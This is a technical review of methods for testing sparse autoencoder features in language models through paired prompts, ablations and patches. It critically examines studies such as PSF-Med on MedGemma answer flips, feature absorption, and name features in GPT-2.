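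This matters for the gated paired test because the gate depends on what activates the feature, while the size of the effect depends on what its direction does in later layers. A low output score is a poor reason to discard a candidate, because the score only counts words on the feature's own list. A feature that shifts the choice between two other words through later layers could score zero. The score is also measured using a very large edit on a prompt where the feature is probably inactive. When the two competing answers are known, a more direct method is to use the gradient to estimate how much an ablation would move the margin. Guo and colleagues found that sets of features chosen by such estimates had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

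Feature choice is also at issue in a dispute about how well SAEs steer models. In January 2025, *AxBench* reported that SAEs did worse than simple baselines. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAE steering averaged 0.165. Adding the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept to the model's activations scored 0.239, and prompting scored 0.894. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that poor feature selection and labelling accounted for much of the gap. When they matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting.

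It is less clear which part of the selection matters. Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores improved benchmark results two- to threefold, but that figure compares their results with previously published ones. In their own rerun, the unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387 at the two layers they tested, and the strictest filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of 86% and 21%. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the output score added only a little, and that features chosen purely for detecting a topic steered well.

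That last finding seems to conflict with *AxBench*, where choosing the best detector for each concept raised the detection score (AUROC) from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. This may be because *AxBench* needed a feature for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between any feature and any tag. Their tags were also simpler than the benchmark's labels, and prompting improved with those tags as well.

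A feature can even track the setting that determines a behaviour without controlling the behaviour. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to adjust its tone to a number in the prompt, such as "anxiety = 0.9". A feature that responds to the size of the number would follow the setting almost perfectly and top any ranking by activation. But changing that feature might not change the tone if later layers derive the tone from other features that respond to the same digits.

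Ranking features by how much their ablation damages the model's predictions can favour features that arise by chance in training. In many models, a few extreme values put most of the variance in the activations along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that several common types of SAE build this direction out of dozens of features, which partly cancel one another in other directions. Ablating one of these features disrupts the cancellation and makes the model's predictions worse, so they dominate the top of the ranking. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no counterpart in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, and excluding features aligned with the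 dominant direction from the ranking removed it in the others.

### Rules for a pair

A sound pair changes one attribute, has the same number of tokens in both prompts and leaves every other token in its place. As an example, take the claim that a feature for past time controls whether the model continues a sentence with "was" or "will". The margin is the logit of "was" minus the logit of "will". These prompts could test it:

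| Role | First prompt | Second prompt | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target pair | Yesterday at noon the shop | Tomorrow at noon the shop | falls sharply |
| Its control pair | Yesterday at noon the shop | Yesterday at dusk the shop | hardly moves |
| Second wording | Last week the mayor | Next week the mayor | falls sharply |
| Its control pair | Last week the mayor | Last week our mayor | hardly moves |

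The experimenter has to count tokens rather than words, because a tokenizer might keep "Yesterday" whole and split "Tomorrow" in two. That would shift every later token by one place, so a patch could no longer match tokens by position. Differences in length can also distort the comparison. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the prompts for a task, the fitted relationship between a feature and the output mostly reflected differences in answer and length.

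Both prompts in each of these pairs also end with the same word, so the model chooses between the same options at the last token. The changed word comes earlier, so it can affect how the model processes every later token.

Any two words differ in more than one respect. "Yesterday" and "Tomorrow" differ in time, but also in spelling and in how common they are, and the future is less certain than the past. One wording is therefore not enough. "Last week" and "Next week" keep the contrast in time but change the words that express it, so a feature that switches within both pairs is less likely to be responding to a particular word. For some behaviours, it is hard to change only one attribute. Making a casual medical question formal changes its vocabulary, grammar and often its length, whereas the agreement pair "The teacher" and "The teachers" differs by a single letter.

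The control pair shows how much the feature and the margin shift just from changing a word. If replacing "noon" with "dusk" shifts the margin by 0.2 and replacing "Yesterday" with "Tomorrow" shifts it by 3, the change from past to future causes most of the larger shift. If the two shifts are similar, either the wording is unsuitable or the model's preference is unstable on that prompt, and an ablation result on that pair would mean little.

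Before any intervention, the experimenter should count the pairs in which the feature is active on the first prompt and inactive throughout the second. The experimenter can discard the other pairs but must report how many there were, because the result then applies only to cases where the feature switches. Discarding pairs after seeing the ablation's effect would be double dipping again.

### Scoring features on edited sentences

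The linguistic pairs of Jing and colleagues follow some of these rules, since each edit is as small as possible and preserves the sentence's meaning. These pairs work well for ranking features, but removing a passive usually changes the sentence's length and word order, so the two sentences don't line up token by token.

To score a feature, they first treat it as simply on or off in each sentence, using its median activation over the whole corpus as the threshold. Two probabilities follow:

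- The probability of sufficiency is how often the feature is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, among pairs where it is off in the edited version.
- The probability of necessity is how often it is off in the edited version, among pairs where it is on in the original.

Suppose the feature switches from off to on in 30 of 50 pairs, stays off in 10, stays on in 8 and switches from on to off in 2. The probability of sufficiency is 30 out of 40, or 0.75, and the probability of necessity is 30 out of 38, or 0.79. Jing and colleagues combine the two using their harmonic mean, which is 0.77 here and would be low if either probability were low. They compute these scores for the quarter of features whose activation differs most within the pairs, then ask a language model to check the ten best. For the features they selected, the average combined score ranged from 0.64 for Chinese morphology to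 0.86 for Chinese syntax.

These averages are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the same pairs that determined the ranking. The median is also a poor threshold for rare features. If a feature is inactive on more than half of the corpus, its median is zero, so every activation, including zero, reaches the threshold.

The names of the two probabilities can also mislead. They describe whether the phenomenon in the text switches the feature, not whether the feature is necessary or sufficient for the model's behaviour. The interventions in the same study show that the two can differ widely. Ablating the politeness features made politeness less prominent in 44% of trials, compared with 20% for random features. For past tense, linking verbs and causality, the advantage over random features was 8 percentage points or less. Clamping the features to 10 had larger effects, but 10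 is several times their usual strength. Even in one of the last layers, the highest activations of the selected English syntax features averaged 2.6.

### "Reasoning" features that follow the wording

A few telltale words can also create high contrast between two sets of text. Written-out reasoning is full of expressions such as "wait" and "let's", so Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether their candidate features responded to these expressions instead of the reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate most, and inserted a few into ordinary web text that contained no reasoning.

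Inserting a few loose words significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the supposed reasoning features, depending on the combination. That range includes effects as small as *d* = 0.2 and takes the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. Counting only large effects, with a *d* of at least 0.8, the share was still 23 to 66% in the 14 combinations reported in most detail.

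Next they examined the 248 candidates that had not responded to the inserted words. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and then look for counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. The model wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature (a false positive), such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the chatty style of a model thinking aloud. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, keeping the logic but changing the style, and tried to stop the feature from activating (a false negative). A false positive counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples, and a false negative counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

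None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the procedure rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many activated on opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or on the formal style of a textbook problem.

Ma, Liang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. A recurring word adds roughly the same vector each time, while the reasoning around it varies, so its contribution is spread over many directions. Suppose the word contributes a value of 1 along one direction, and the reasoning contributes a vector of the same length spread over 100 directions, with a typical value of 0.1 in each. A penalty that lowers every activation by 0.3, and sets any below 0.3 to zero, would leave the word's feature at 0.7 and erase nearly all of the rest. Their proof assumes an idealised SAE that already has all the right directions, so it shows that the penalty can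 favour such cues, but not how often this happens in practice.

A determined search for counterexamples might also rule out many features that researchers accept as good. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new text resembling the examples that activate a feature. Many interpretable features often failed to activate on the new text, even though human judges confirmed that it resembled the original examples. Ma, Liang and colleagues also point out that a model could represent reasoning across many features, which a search for single features would miss.

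Their results count against the label "reasoning" but don't show that the features have no effect on the output. When they steered three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B at twice their highest activation, accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The drop could come from general damage to the model, so it doesn't show that the features play a role in reasoning.

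Both kinds of counterexample are useful for a gated paired test. The false positives can serve as active non-target prompts, because they activate the feature but contain no reasoning. The false negatives contain reasoning but don't activate the feature, so the gate would stay closed on them.

### Features that stay silent when their concept is present

False negatives can also result from the way SAEs divide up related concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most words that do, but it did not fire on "short", even though the model could still give that word's first letter. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

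Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the direction in the model's activations that represents "starts with S". The feature for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with this direction as the main feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to spell the word, but ablating only the part that didn't lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect. The feature for "short" represented the first letter in place of the main feature, which they call feature absorption.

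Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to use few features at once. The word "short" always starts with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active features. The SAE can use just one, with no loss of accuracy, by building the S direction into the feature for "short" and leaving the general S feature inactive on that word. In a toy model with four known features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the broader one stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

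Later work has made the idea more exact. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as a broad concept's feature failing to activate on part of a narrower concept that falls under it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it is cheaper for an SAE to merge related concepts. They use the word for a somewhat different case, in which a broad concept such as fruit and its narrower members, such as apple and banana, collapse into one shared direction. With *k* narrower concepts active, the shared direction becomes cheaper when the penalty λ per active feature exceeds

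$$\lambda_c = \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

where α measures how far each narrower concept departs from the shared direction. One can get the same formula by comparing two costs. Separate features cost *k*λ. A single shared feature costs λ plus an error of α² for each of the *k* concepts, and this total is lower once (*k* − 1)λ exceeds *k*α². On synthetic data, the formula predicted the changeover to within 15% in all 30 settings they tried. Tian and colleagues add indirect support from real models: across seven types of SAE, features became less reliable on average as the SAEs got wider.

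Absorption makes a gated intervention miss cases. If the gate opens only when the "starts with S" feature is active, it stays closed on "short", and the measured effect there is exactly zero even though the model is using the first letter. The average effect over all words that start with S then understates the concept's influence. Switching to a different SAE can reduce the misses, but usually at the expense of more false activations. In tests by Chanin and colleagues, SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while SAEs with many active features tended to have ones that missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

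Absorption can also make it unclear why a feature doesn't fire on a prompt. If the past-time feature fires on "Last week" but not on "Yesterday", it may not represent past time in general, or a feature for the word "yesterday" may have absorbed the past-time direction. The experimenter can check by ablating the "yesterday" feature twice, first removing its whole contribution and then removing everything except its component along the past-time direction. If only the first ablation moves the margin, absorption is the likely explanation. Adding the "yesterday" feature to the gate would then cover the missing case, but the experiment would be testing two features instead of one.

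## A paired single-feature study of answer changes in a medical model

The published study closest to a gated paired test is *PSF-Med*, in which Sadanandan and Behzadan investigated why MedGemma 4B, Google's medical model, changes its answer when someone rewords a question about a chest X-ray. For one image, the model answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" The study includes pairs of prompts, a feature whose activation differs between them, a paired difference patch and an ablation.

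### The 158 flips

Sadanandan and Behzadan used GPT-4 to write three to five rewordings of each of 19,748 questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital and a Spanish one. They counted a question as flipped if the model's yes/no answer to any rewording differed from its answer to the original. MedGemma 4B flipped on 15.6% of the Boston questions and 42.4% of the Spanish ones. Only 4.8% of the individual Boston rewordings changed the answer; the rate per question is higher because each question has several rewordings. In August 2026, SAIL Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, tested several newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the 500 hardest questions from each of three datasets. The models changed their answers on 5.7 to 11.1% of the pairs of original and reworded questions.

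To study the cause, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 of MedGemma 4B's flips on the Boston images. They kept only pairs with a clear yes or no answer to both prompts and a similarity score above 0.95 from BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text.

A similarity score can miss a change in meaning. One of the pairs is "Does this show atelectasis?" (answered no) and "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" (answered yes). Atelectasis is the collapse of lung tissue, but "collapsed lung" is also the everyday name for a pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat "collapsed lung" as a synonym for pneumothorax elsewhere in the study. So the model may have answered differently because it treated the questions as being about different conditions.

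SAIL Lab has since filtered the benchmark with a second language model and had clinicians audit 1,200 pairs. MedGemma 4B still changes its answer on 8.3% of the Boston pairs that remain, so bad rewordings do not explain all the flips. Auditing the 158 pairs in the same way would show how many of them keep the same meaning.

### How they found Feature 3818

Sadanandan and Behzadan applied an SAE with 16,384 features to the model's activity in layer 17 of 34, at the final token of each prompt. For each pair, they computed how much every feature's activation changed between the original question and the rewording. Feature 3818 consistently showed one of the largest changes, and the size of its change correlated at 0.71 with the shift in the margin between "Yes" and "No".

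Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) describe one pair in detail in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a companion paper on the same feature. For "Is there pleural effusion?" the feature's activation was 0 and the margin was 8.75, a confident yes. For "Is pleural fluid present?" the activation was 268 and the margin was −0.625, a slight no.

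They then tested the feature on the same 158 pairs they had used to find it. This double dipping is mild because they ranked features by how much their activation changed, not by their effect on the answer. But the ranking still favours features whose changes happen to be large in these particular pairs, and a larger change means a larger patch. To avoid this, they could choose the feature on half of the pairs and patch the other half, keeping pairs that share an image in the same half.

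The researchers picked layer 17 because flips were most predictable there, and they report how well "Feature 3818" predicts flips at seven layers, with an AUROC of 0.58 at layer 10, 0.76 at layer 17 and 0.59 at layer 25. But each layer normally has its own SAE with its own numbering. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) explains that a feature in one layer may correspond to a differently numbered feature in another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that even two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn the same features in a different order. Unless someone has matched the features across layers, feature 3818 at layer 15 has no particular connection to feature 3818 at layer 17.

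Sadanandan and Behzadan don't describe any matching. They may have applied the layer-17 SAE to the activity at every layer. Because neighbouring layers have similar activity, that would explain why the feature's average activation rises smoothly from 42 at layer 10 to 302 at layer 17, then falls to 89 at layer 25. The peak at layer 17 could then simply reflect where the SAE was trained.

One remedy is to match features between layers by comparing their decoder directions. Another is to use a crosscoder, an SAE variant trained on several layers at once. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes a crosscoder for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of the underlying model, but lists matching features across layers as an open problem.

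### Which Gemma the SAE belongs to

*PSF-Med* describes both MedGemma 4B and the SAE as based on Gemma 2, but both are based on Gemma 3. Sellergren, Steiner and colleagues (2025) state in *MedGemma Technical Report* that MedGemma builds on Gemma 3. The SAE comes from Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a collection trained on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. The "2" in "Gemma Scope 2" refers to the second release of the SAEs, not the second generation of Gemma. The mistake is therefore only in the description, and the SAE comes from the right model family for MedGemma.

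A smaller mismatch remains because Google trained the SAE on the general chat model, and MedGemma has had further medical training. In the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan checked the SAE on 100 medical and 100 general text prompts, and it accounted for about 99.7% of the variance in MedGemma's activity on both. This is reassuring, but a few extreme values can make up most of the variance in a model's activity, as Delisle and Tan found in several other models, so the SAE could score this well and still lose information that affects the answer. A more direct check would be to replace the layer 17 activity with the SAE's approximation while the model answers the X-ray questions, and count how many answers change.

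### What activates the feature

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret Feature 3818 as responding to formal clinical language. They propose that a formal question activates the feature and makes the model cautious, so it tends to answer no, whereas a casual question leaves the feature nearly inactive and the model is more likely to answer yes.

To rule out a response to particular words, such as "evidence", they report two token-controlled pairs:

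| What the pair holds constant | Formal wording | Activation | Casual wording | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "evidence" | "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 | "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| The condition | "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 | "Big heart?" | 23 |

The first pair shows that the word "evidence" is not enough to activate the feature strongly. But the two pairs can't establish that formality is the cause, because in both the formal question is a complete sentence and the casual one is a fragment. A feature that responds to complete sentences would give the same results.

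A better control would vary the phrasing and the medical term separately, using four complete sentences: "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly?", "Is there evidence of a big heart?", "Does this show cardiomegaly?" and "Does this show a big heart?" The feature's activation should differ between the "Is there evidence of" and "Does this show" questions if it responds to phrasing, and between the "cardiomegaly" and "big heart" questions if it responds to technical vocabulary. Running this test on all 23 findings that appear in the flips would show whether either pattern is general.

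The activations reported in the companion paper also conflict with those in *PSF-Med*:

| Phrasing | Activation in *PSF-Med* | Activation in the companion paper |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there evidence of …?" | 302–386 | 0 for pulmonary nodules, 0 for a mass |
| "Can you see …?" | 0–50 | 185 for lumps in the lungs, 140 for a tumour |
| "Does this show …?" | 0–50 | 296 for pneumothorax |

In the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan propose that the feature separates questions about the presence of a condition from questions about ruling it out, rather than simply separating formal from casual language. The feature's activation averaged 344.5 on four questions about the presence of pneumothorax and was 0 on all four questions about ruling it out, such as "Can you rule out pneumothorax?"

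This does not explain the flips either. The benchmark's filter is meant to remove pairs in which one question asks about presence and the other about absence, because opposite answers to those would be correct. Both questions in the pleural effusion pair ask about presence, yet the activations are 0 and 268. Also, all the presence and exclusion questions concerned one condition on one image, so the pattern may not hold for other conditions or images.

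It is therefore unclear what Feature 3818 responds to. This weakens the explanation of why rewording a question changes the answer, but the feature could still affect the answer whatever its correct label is.

### Which way the answers change

Of the 158 flips, 94 went from yes on the original question to no on the rewording, and 64 (41%) went from no to yes. The second group doesn't necessarily contradict the account in *PSF-Med*, which predicts a change from no to yes if the original was formal and the rewording casual. In one published example that fits the account, the model answered no to "Is the lung hyperinflated?" and yes to "Does this chest X-ray show signs of hyperinflation?"

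The atelectasis pair does contradict it. The model answered no to the casual "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to the formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" If the two questions mean the same thing, formality had the opposite effect here.

One could measure how common such exceptions are from the existing data by checking, for each of the 158 pairs, whether the wording with the higher activation got the "no". Among the pairs where the activation differs, this should happen in nearly all of them if the account is right, and in about half if the feature is unrelated to the direction of the change. The test doesn't require judging which wording is more formal, so it would work even if the label is wrong.

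### Patching the flipped pairs

In the pleural effusion pair, applying the paired difference patch to the rewording raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, which restored the original answer of yes. The patch recovered 2.625 logits of the 9.375-logit gap, or 28%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared this with patches for ten random features, which recovered 8% of the gap on average, or 0.75 logits. They chose random features whose activation barely changed in this pair, so these patches should have had almost no effect. The patch may have removed something besides the feature's own contribution, such as the decoder's offset. Running the same code with the activation difference set to zero would test this, because the margin should then stay exactly the same.

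*PSF-Med* extends the patch to all 158 pairs. On average, the patch recovered 44.8% of the gap (95% interval 40.1 to 49.5%) and moved the margin by 1.31 logits. The median recovery was 41.2%, so a few extreme ratios don't explain the average. The answer returned to the original in 23 pairs, or 15%.

The patch recovered more than half the gap in 62 pairs, but at least 39 of them kept the changed answer. In the pairs that kept it, the margin must have been further from zero on the rewording than on the original.

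Recovery varied little between medical findings, from 39.7% for atelectasis to 48.2% for an enlarged heart, but it varied a lot between individual pairs. In 43 pairs, the patch recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The feature's activation changed by an average of 82 in the low-recovery pairs and 241 in the high-recovery pairs.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature matters most when it changes most. But a patch based on a difference of 241 also moves the model's activity about three times as far as one based on 82, and a larger edit in many other directions might move the margin further too. Patching each pair with edits of the same size in random directions would separate the feature's effect from that of the edit's size.

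### The pairs that did not flip

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the patch on 158 pairs where the model had given the same answer to both wordings. The margin changed by only 0.03 logits on average, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.11. They take this as confirmation that the patch targets the mechanism behind the flips.

However, they don't say that these pairs had activation differences as large as those in the flipped pairs. The companion paper gives a reason to doubt that they did. In a sample of 30 pairs that did not flip, Feature 3818 changed in only three, by 15, 140 and 185. In the other 27, the patch would have had nothing to subtract. If the 158 control pairs are similar, most of the patches did nothing, and the average had to be close to zero whatever the feature does.

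An average near zero can also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out. With 158 pairs, the width of the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits, so some margins changed. If only a tenth of the pairs had a non-zero patch, a typical change in those pairs would have been around 1.6 logits, at least as large as the average shift in the flipped pairs. This is only an illustration, since the true proportion is unknown, but it is compatible with the published average.

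The right control is to apply the patch to non-flipped pairs with the same activation differences as the flipped ones and measure the average absolute change in the margin. If the patch also moved those margins by about 1.3 logits, feature 3818 would influence the answer in general, and an answer would flip only when the margin was already close to zero. The feature would still have a causal effect, but not one specific to flips.

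### Ablating the feature on every question

Sadanandan and Behzadan also set Feature 3818 to zero throughout a test on 4,407 Boston questions. They tracked accuracy and two measures of whether the model uses the image: how often its answer stays the same when they replace the X-ray with a blank image, and how often its answer changes when they replace the X-ray with another patient's.

| | Questions that flip | Accuracy | Same answer with blank image | New answer with another X-ray |
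|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Feature 3818 ablated | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Feature 11042 ablated | 15.4% | 78.1% | 66.3% | 30.9% |

They describe the ablation as applying to every input, but like any ablation it is gated in practice, because it has no effect where the feature is inactive. If the feature is active on only one wording of a question, the ablation changes only the model's response to that wording. The flip rate then falls because one answer has moved towards the other. The overall rate also includes any questions on which the feature never fired, and they do not report a separate rate for the questions on which it did.

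A model can also stop flipping by giving the same answer to everything. In the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma only to be consistent, and it learned to answer yes to every question. The ablation did not go that far, because accuracy fell by just 1.3 percentage points and the model's answers came to depend slightly more on the image. But Sadanandan and Behzadan did not report how the ablation changed false positives and false negatives. If the feature makes the model cautious, removing it should produce more yes answers, including some false positives. Counting the two kinds of error separately would test this explanation and show the intervention's medical drawbacks.

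The ablation results also partly address the concern about double dipping. The flip rate fell by 4.8 percentage points on 4,407 questions, or about 212 questions, so even if all 158 selected flips disappeared, at least 54 of the improvements must have come from other questions. On the Spanish images, which were not used in the selection, ablation reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%, a relative fall of 20%, compared with 31% on the Boston images.

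Feature 11042 is a useful control because its average activation is similar to that of Feature 3818 (289 against 302), but it does not predict flips. Removing it has a tiny effect, which suggests that removing just any strongly active feature is not enough to produce a large one. However, it is only one feature, and subtracting many random directions wherever Feature 3818 fires would be a stronger control.

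Other features also seem to contribute. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that altering any one of the five features with the largest activation changes, including Feature 3818, reduced flips by 18 to 31%. The weakest of the five had more than half the effect of Feature 3818. Ablating a separate set of five features together, chosen because they predicted flips well, reduced the flip rate by only 10%. Ablating the first five singly and in combination would show whether the ablations prevent different flips or largely the same ones.

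The effect also depended on the kind of rewording. Ablation reduced flips by 38% for changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", by 35% for changes in formality, and by 19% for synonyms. This fits a feature that responds more to phrasing than to vocabulary, although the synonym result suggests that phrasing is not the only factor.

They compared the ablation with a program that rewrote questions as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which lowered the flip rate to 12.4%. That rate is surprisingly high, because two wordings rewritten as the same sentence could not produce a flip. The model was set to give the same answer whenever it received the same image and text. The remaining flips must come from questions that the program left unchanged, which it did in 12% of cases, or rewrote inconsistently. A program that recognised more findings might therefore prevent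 more flips than the ablation, without access to the model's internal activity.

In the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan also used the discovery of Feature 3818 to decide where to fine-tune the model. Training small add-on modules in layers 15 to 19 for both consistency and accuracy cut the flip rate on a set of yes/no questions from 14.6% to 4.4%. But when they compared layers on a validation set, modules in layers 0 to 10 reduced the average difference in margin by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19. So the success of fine-tuning near layer 17 is not evidence that Feature 3818 causes the flips.

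## Removing one feature where the expected effect is known in advance

Nobody knows what Feature 3818 in the medical model detects, so nobody could predict the effect of removing it. Tasks with one right answer avoid this problem. If a feature represents "Mary" as the answer to a question, ablating it should lower the model's preference for "Mary" on prompts where that is the answer and have little effect on other prompts.

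### Names in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tests GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The prompts use 16 names, seven places and seven objects. On every prompt, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one, by an average margin of 3.73.

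Munigety trained a small SAE (1,024 features) on the model's layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer (average activation 30 to 52) and weakly active or silent when it was the repeated name (0 to 7). The name appears in the prompt in both cases, so these features depend on its role and not just its presence.

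Munigety then ablated the ten most selective features one at a time. On prompts where a feature's own name was the right answer, the margin fell by an average of 0.67 logits, or about 18%, ranging from 0.30 for Eve to 1.16 for Jane. On all other prompts the margin hardly changed, but this is uninformative because the features are nearly inactive there, so ablating them could not have had much effect. Some of the 0.67 drop may come from general disturbance, since the experiment did not include a random edit of the same size.

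Ablating many of the features together did surprisingly little:

| Features ablated | Average margin | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

This table is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the network has redundant ways of finding the name, though the conclusion may well be right. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names. On a random prompt, there is a 10 in 16 chance that one of them is the feature for the right answer, and ablating the other nine removes little. The ten features' separate effects average 0.65 logits, so ablating all ten should lower the overall average by about 10/16 of that, or 0.41, which is close to the observed 0.39. In effect, the experiment still removed at most one feature per prompt, so it could not show whether several features are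 redundant. The last five features added nothing, perhaps because they duplicate names that the first ten already cover.

The single ablations are the better evidence of redundancy, because more than 80% of the margin remains after the feature for the right name is removed. Other features at the same token may carry the name too, since about 87 are active there. Later layers may also copy the name again from the start of the sentence, which an edit at the last token doesn't change. Munigety found some sign of this. Copying the output of one attention head in layer 10 from a prompt with different names transferred 11% of the difference in the margin, although copying the output of a single head in layer 9 transferred all of it.

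To separate the two explanations, one could take only the prompts whose answer is "Mary" and ablate the features active at that token one after another. If the margin stayed high after nearly all information about the name had been removed from the token, the margin would have to come from the later layers.

The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, yet ablating it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for Jane had a ratio of 19, and ablating it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. A correlation that strong could arise by chance with so few features, and the ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. Still, these results don't support choosing a feature by its selectivity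 alone.

Munigety also changed the sentence to the form "it was Tom who handed a book to". The features stayed nearly as active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. (The 0.89 comes from a separate run on the original wording, which gives an idea of how much the 0.67 might vary.)

### Features for a single word

Some features fire on only one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". Ablating such a feature should make the model less likely to produce that word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* surveyed 3.9 million features in six models, ranging in size from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B, and ablated at most 328 per layer. The researchers chose features whose decoder direction points towards one word's embedding (the vector that represents the word when it enters the model) and much less towards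 any other word's. They subtracted each chosen feature wherever it fired in ordinary web text and recorded how the logit of its word changed at those tokens.

Part of the expected effect follows from how the features were chosen. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same vectors to represent words at the input and to score them at the output, so removing a direction that points towards a word's vector will tend to lower that word's logit. The behaviour is also modest, because the logit is for the next token and "triangle" seldom follows "triangle".

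The controls were random features with a similar typical activation, but these may be inactive at the tokens where the tested feature fires. Their median effect was between 0 and 0.0012 logits, depending on the model and SAE, which suggests that most of them were inactive there. Beating these controls therefore shows that the ablation has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than that of another edit of equal size.

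For a second, more demanding set of controls, the researchers took the remaining features whose directions were closest to each word's embedding. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, ablating these controls lowered the word's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features. Much of the effect in that layer therefore seems to come from rough alignment with the embedding. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested, but their directions were also closer to the embedding than those of the controls.

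Against the random controls, ablation significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 layers:

| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
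| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

(Llama Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Llama models. BatchTopK SAEs keep only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens.)

A statistically significant drop can be tiny. In the five Gemma rows, the median feature lowered its word's logit by between 0.002 and 0.027. A few features with large effects raise the average drops well above these medians.

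In the Gemma models, the effect grows with depth. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Late features have few layers between them and the output, so removing them changes the logits directly. Removing an early feature disturbs the layers that follow more than it changes the final score. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit this pattern. Its average drop was largest in layer 1, at 1.83 logits, and had fallen to 0.28 by layer 29.

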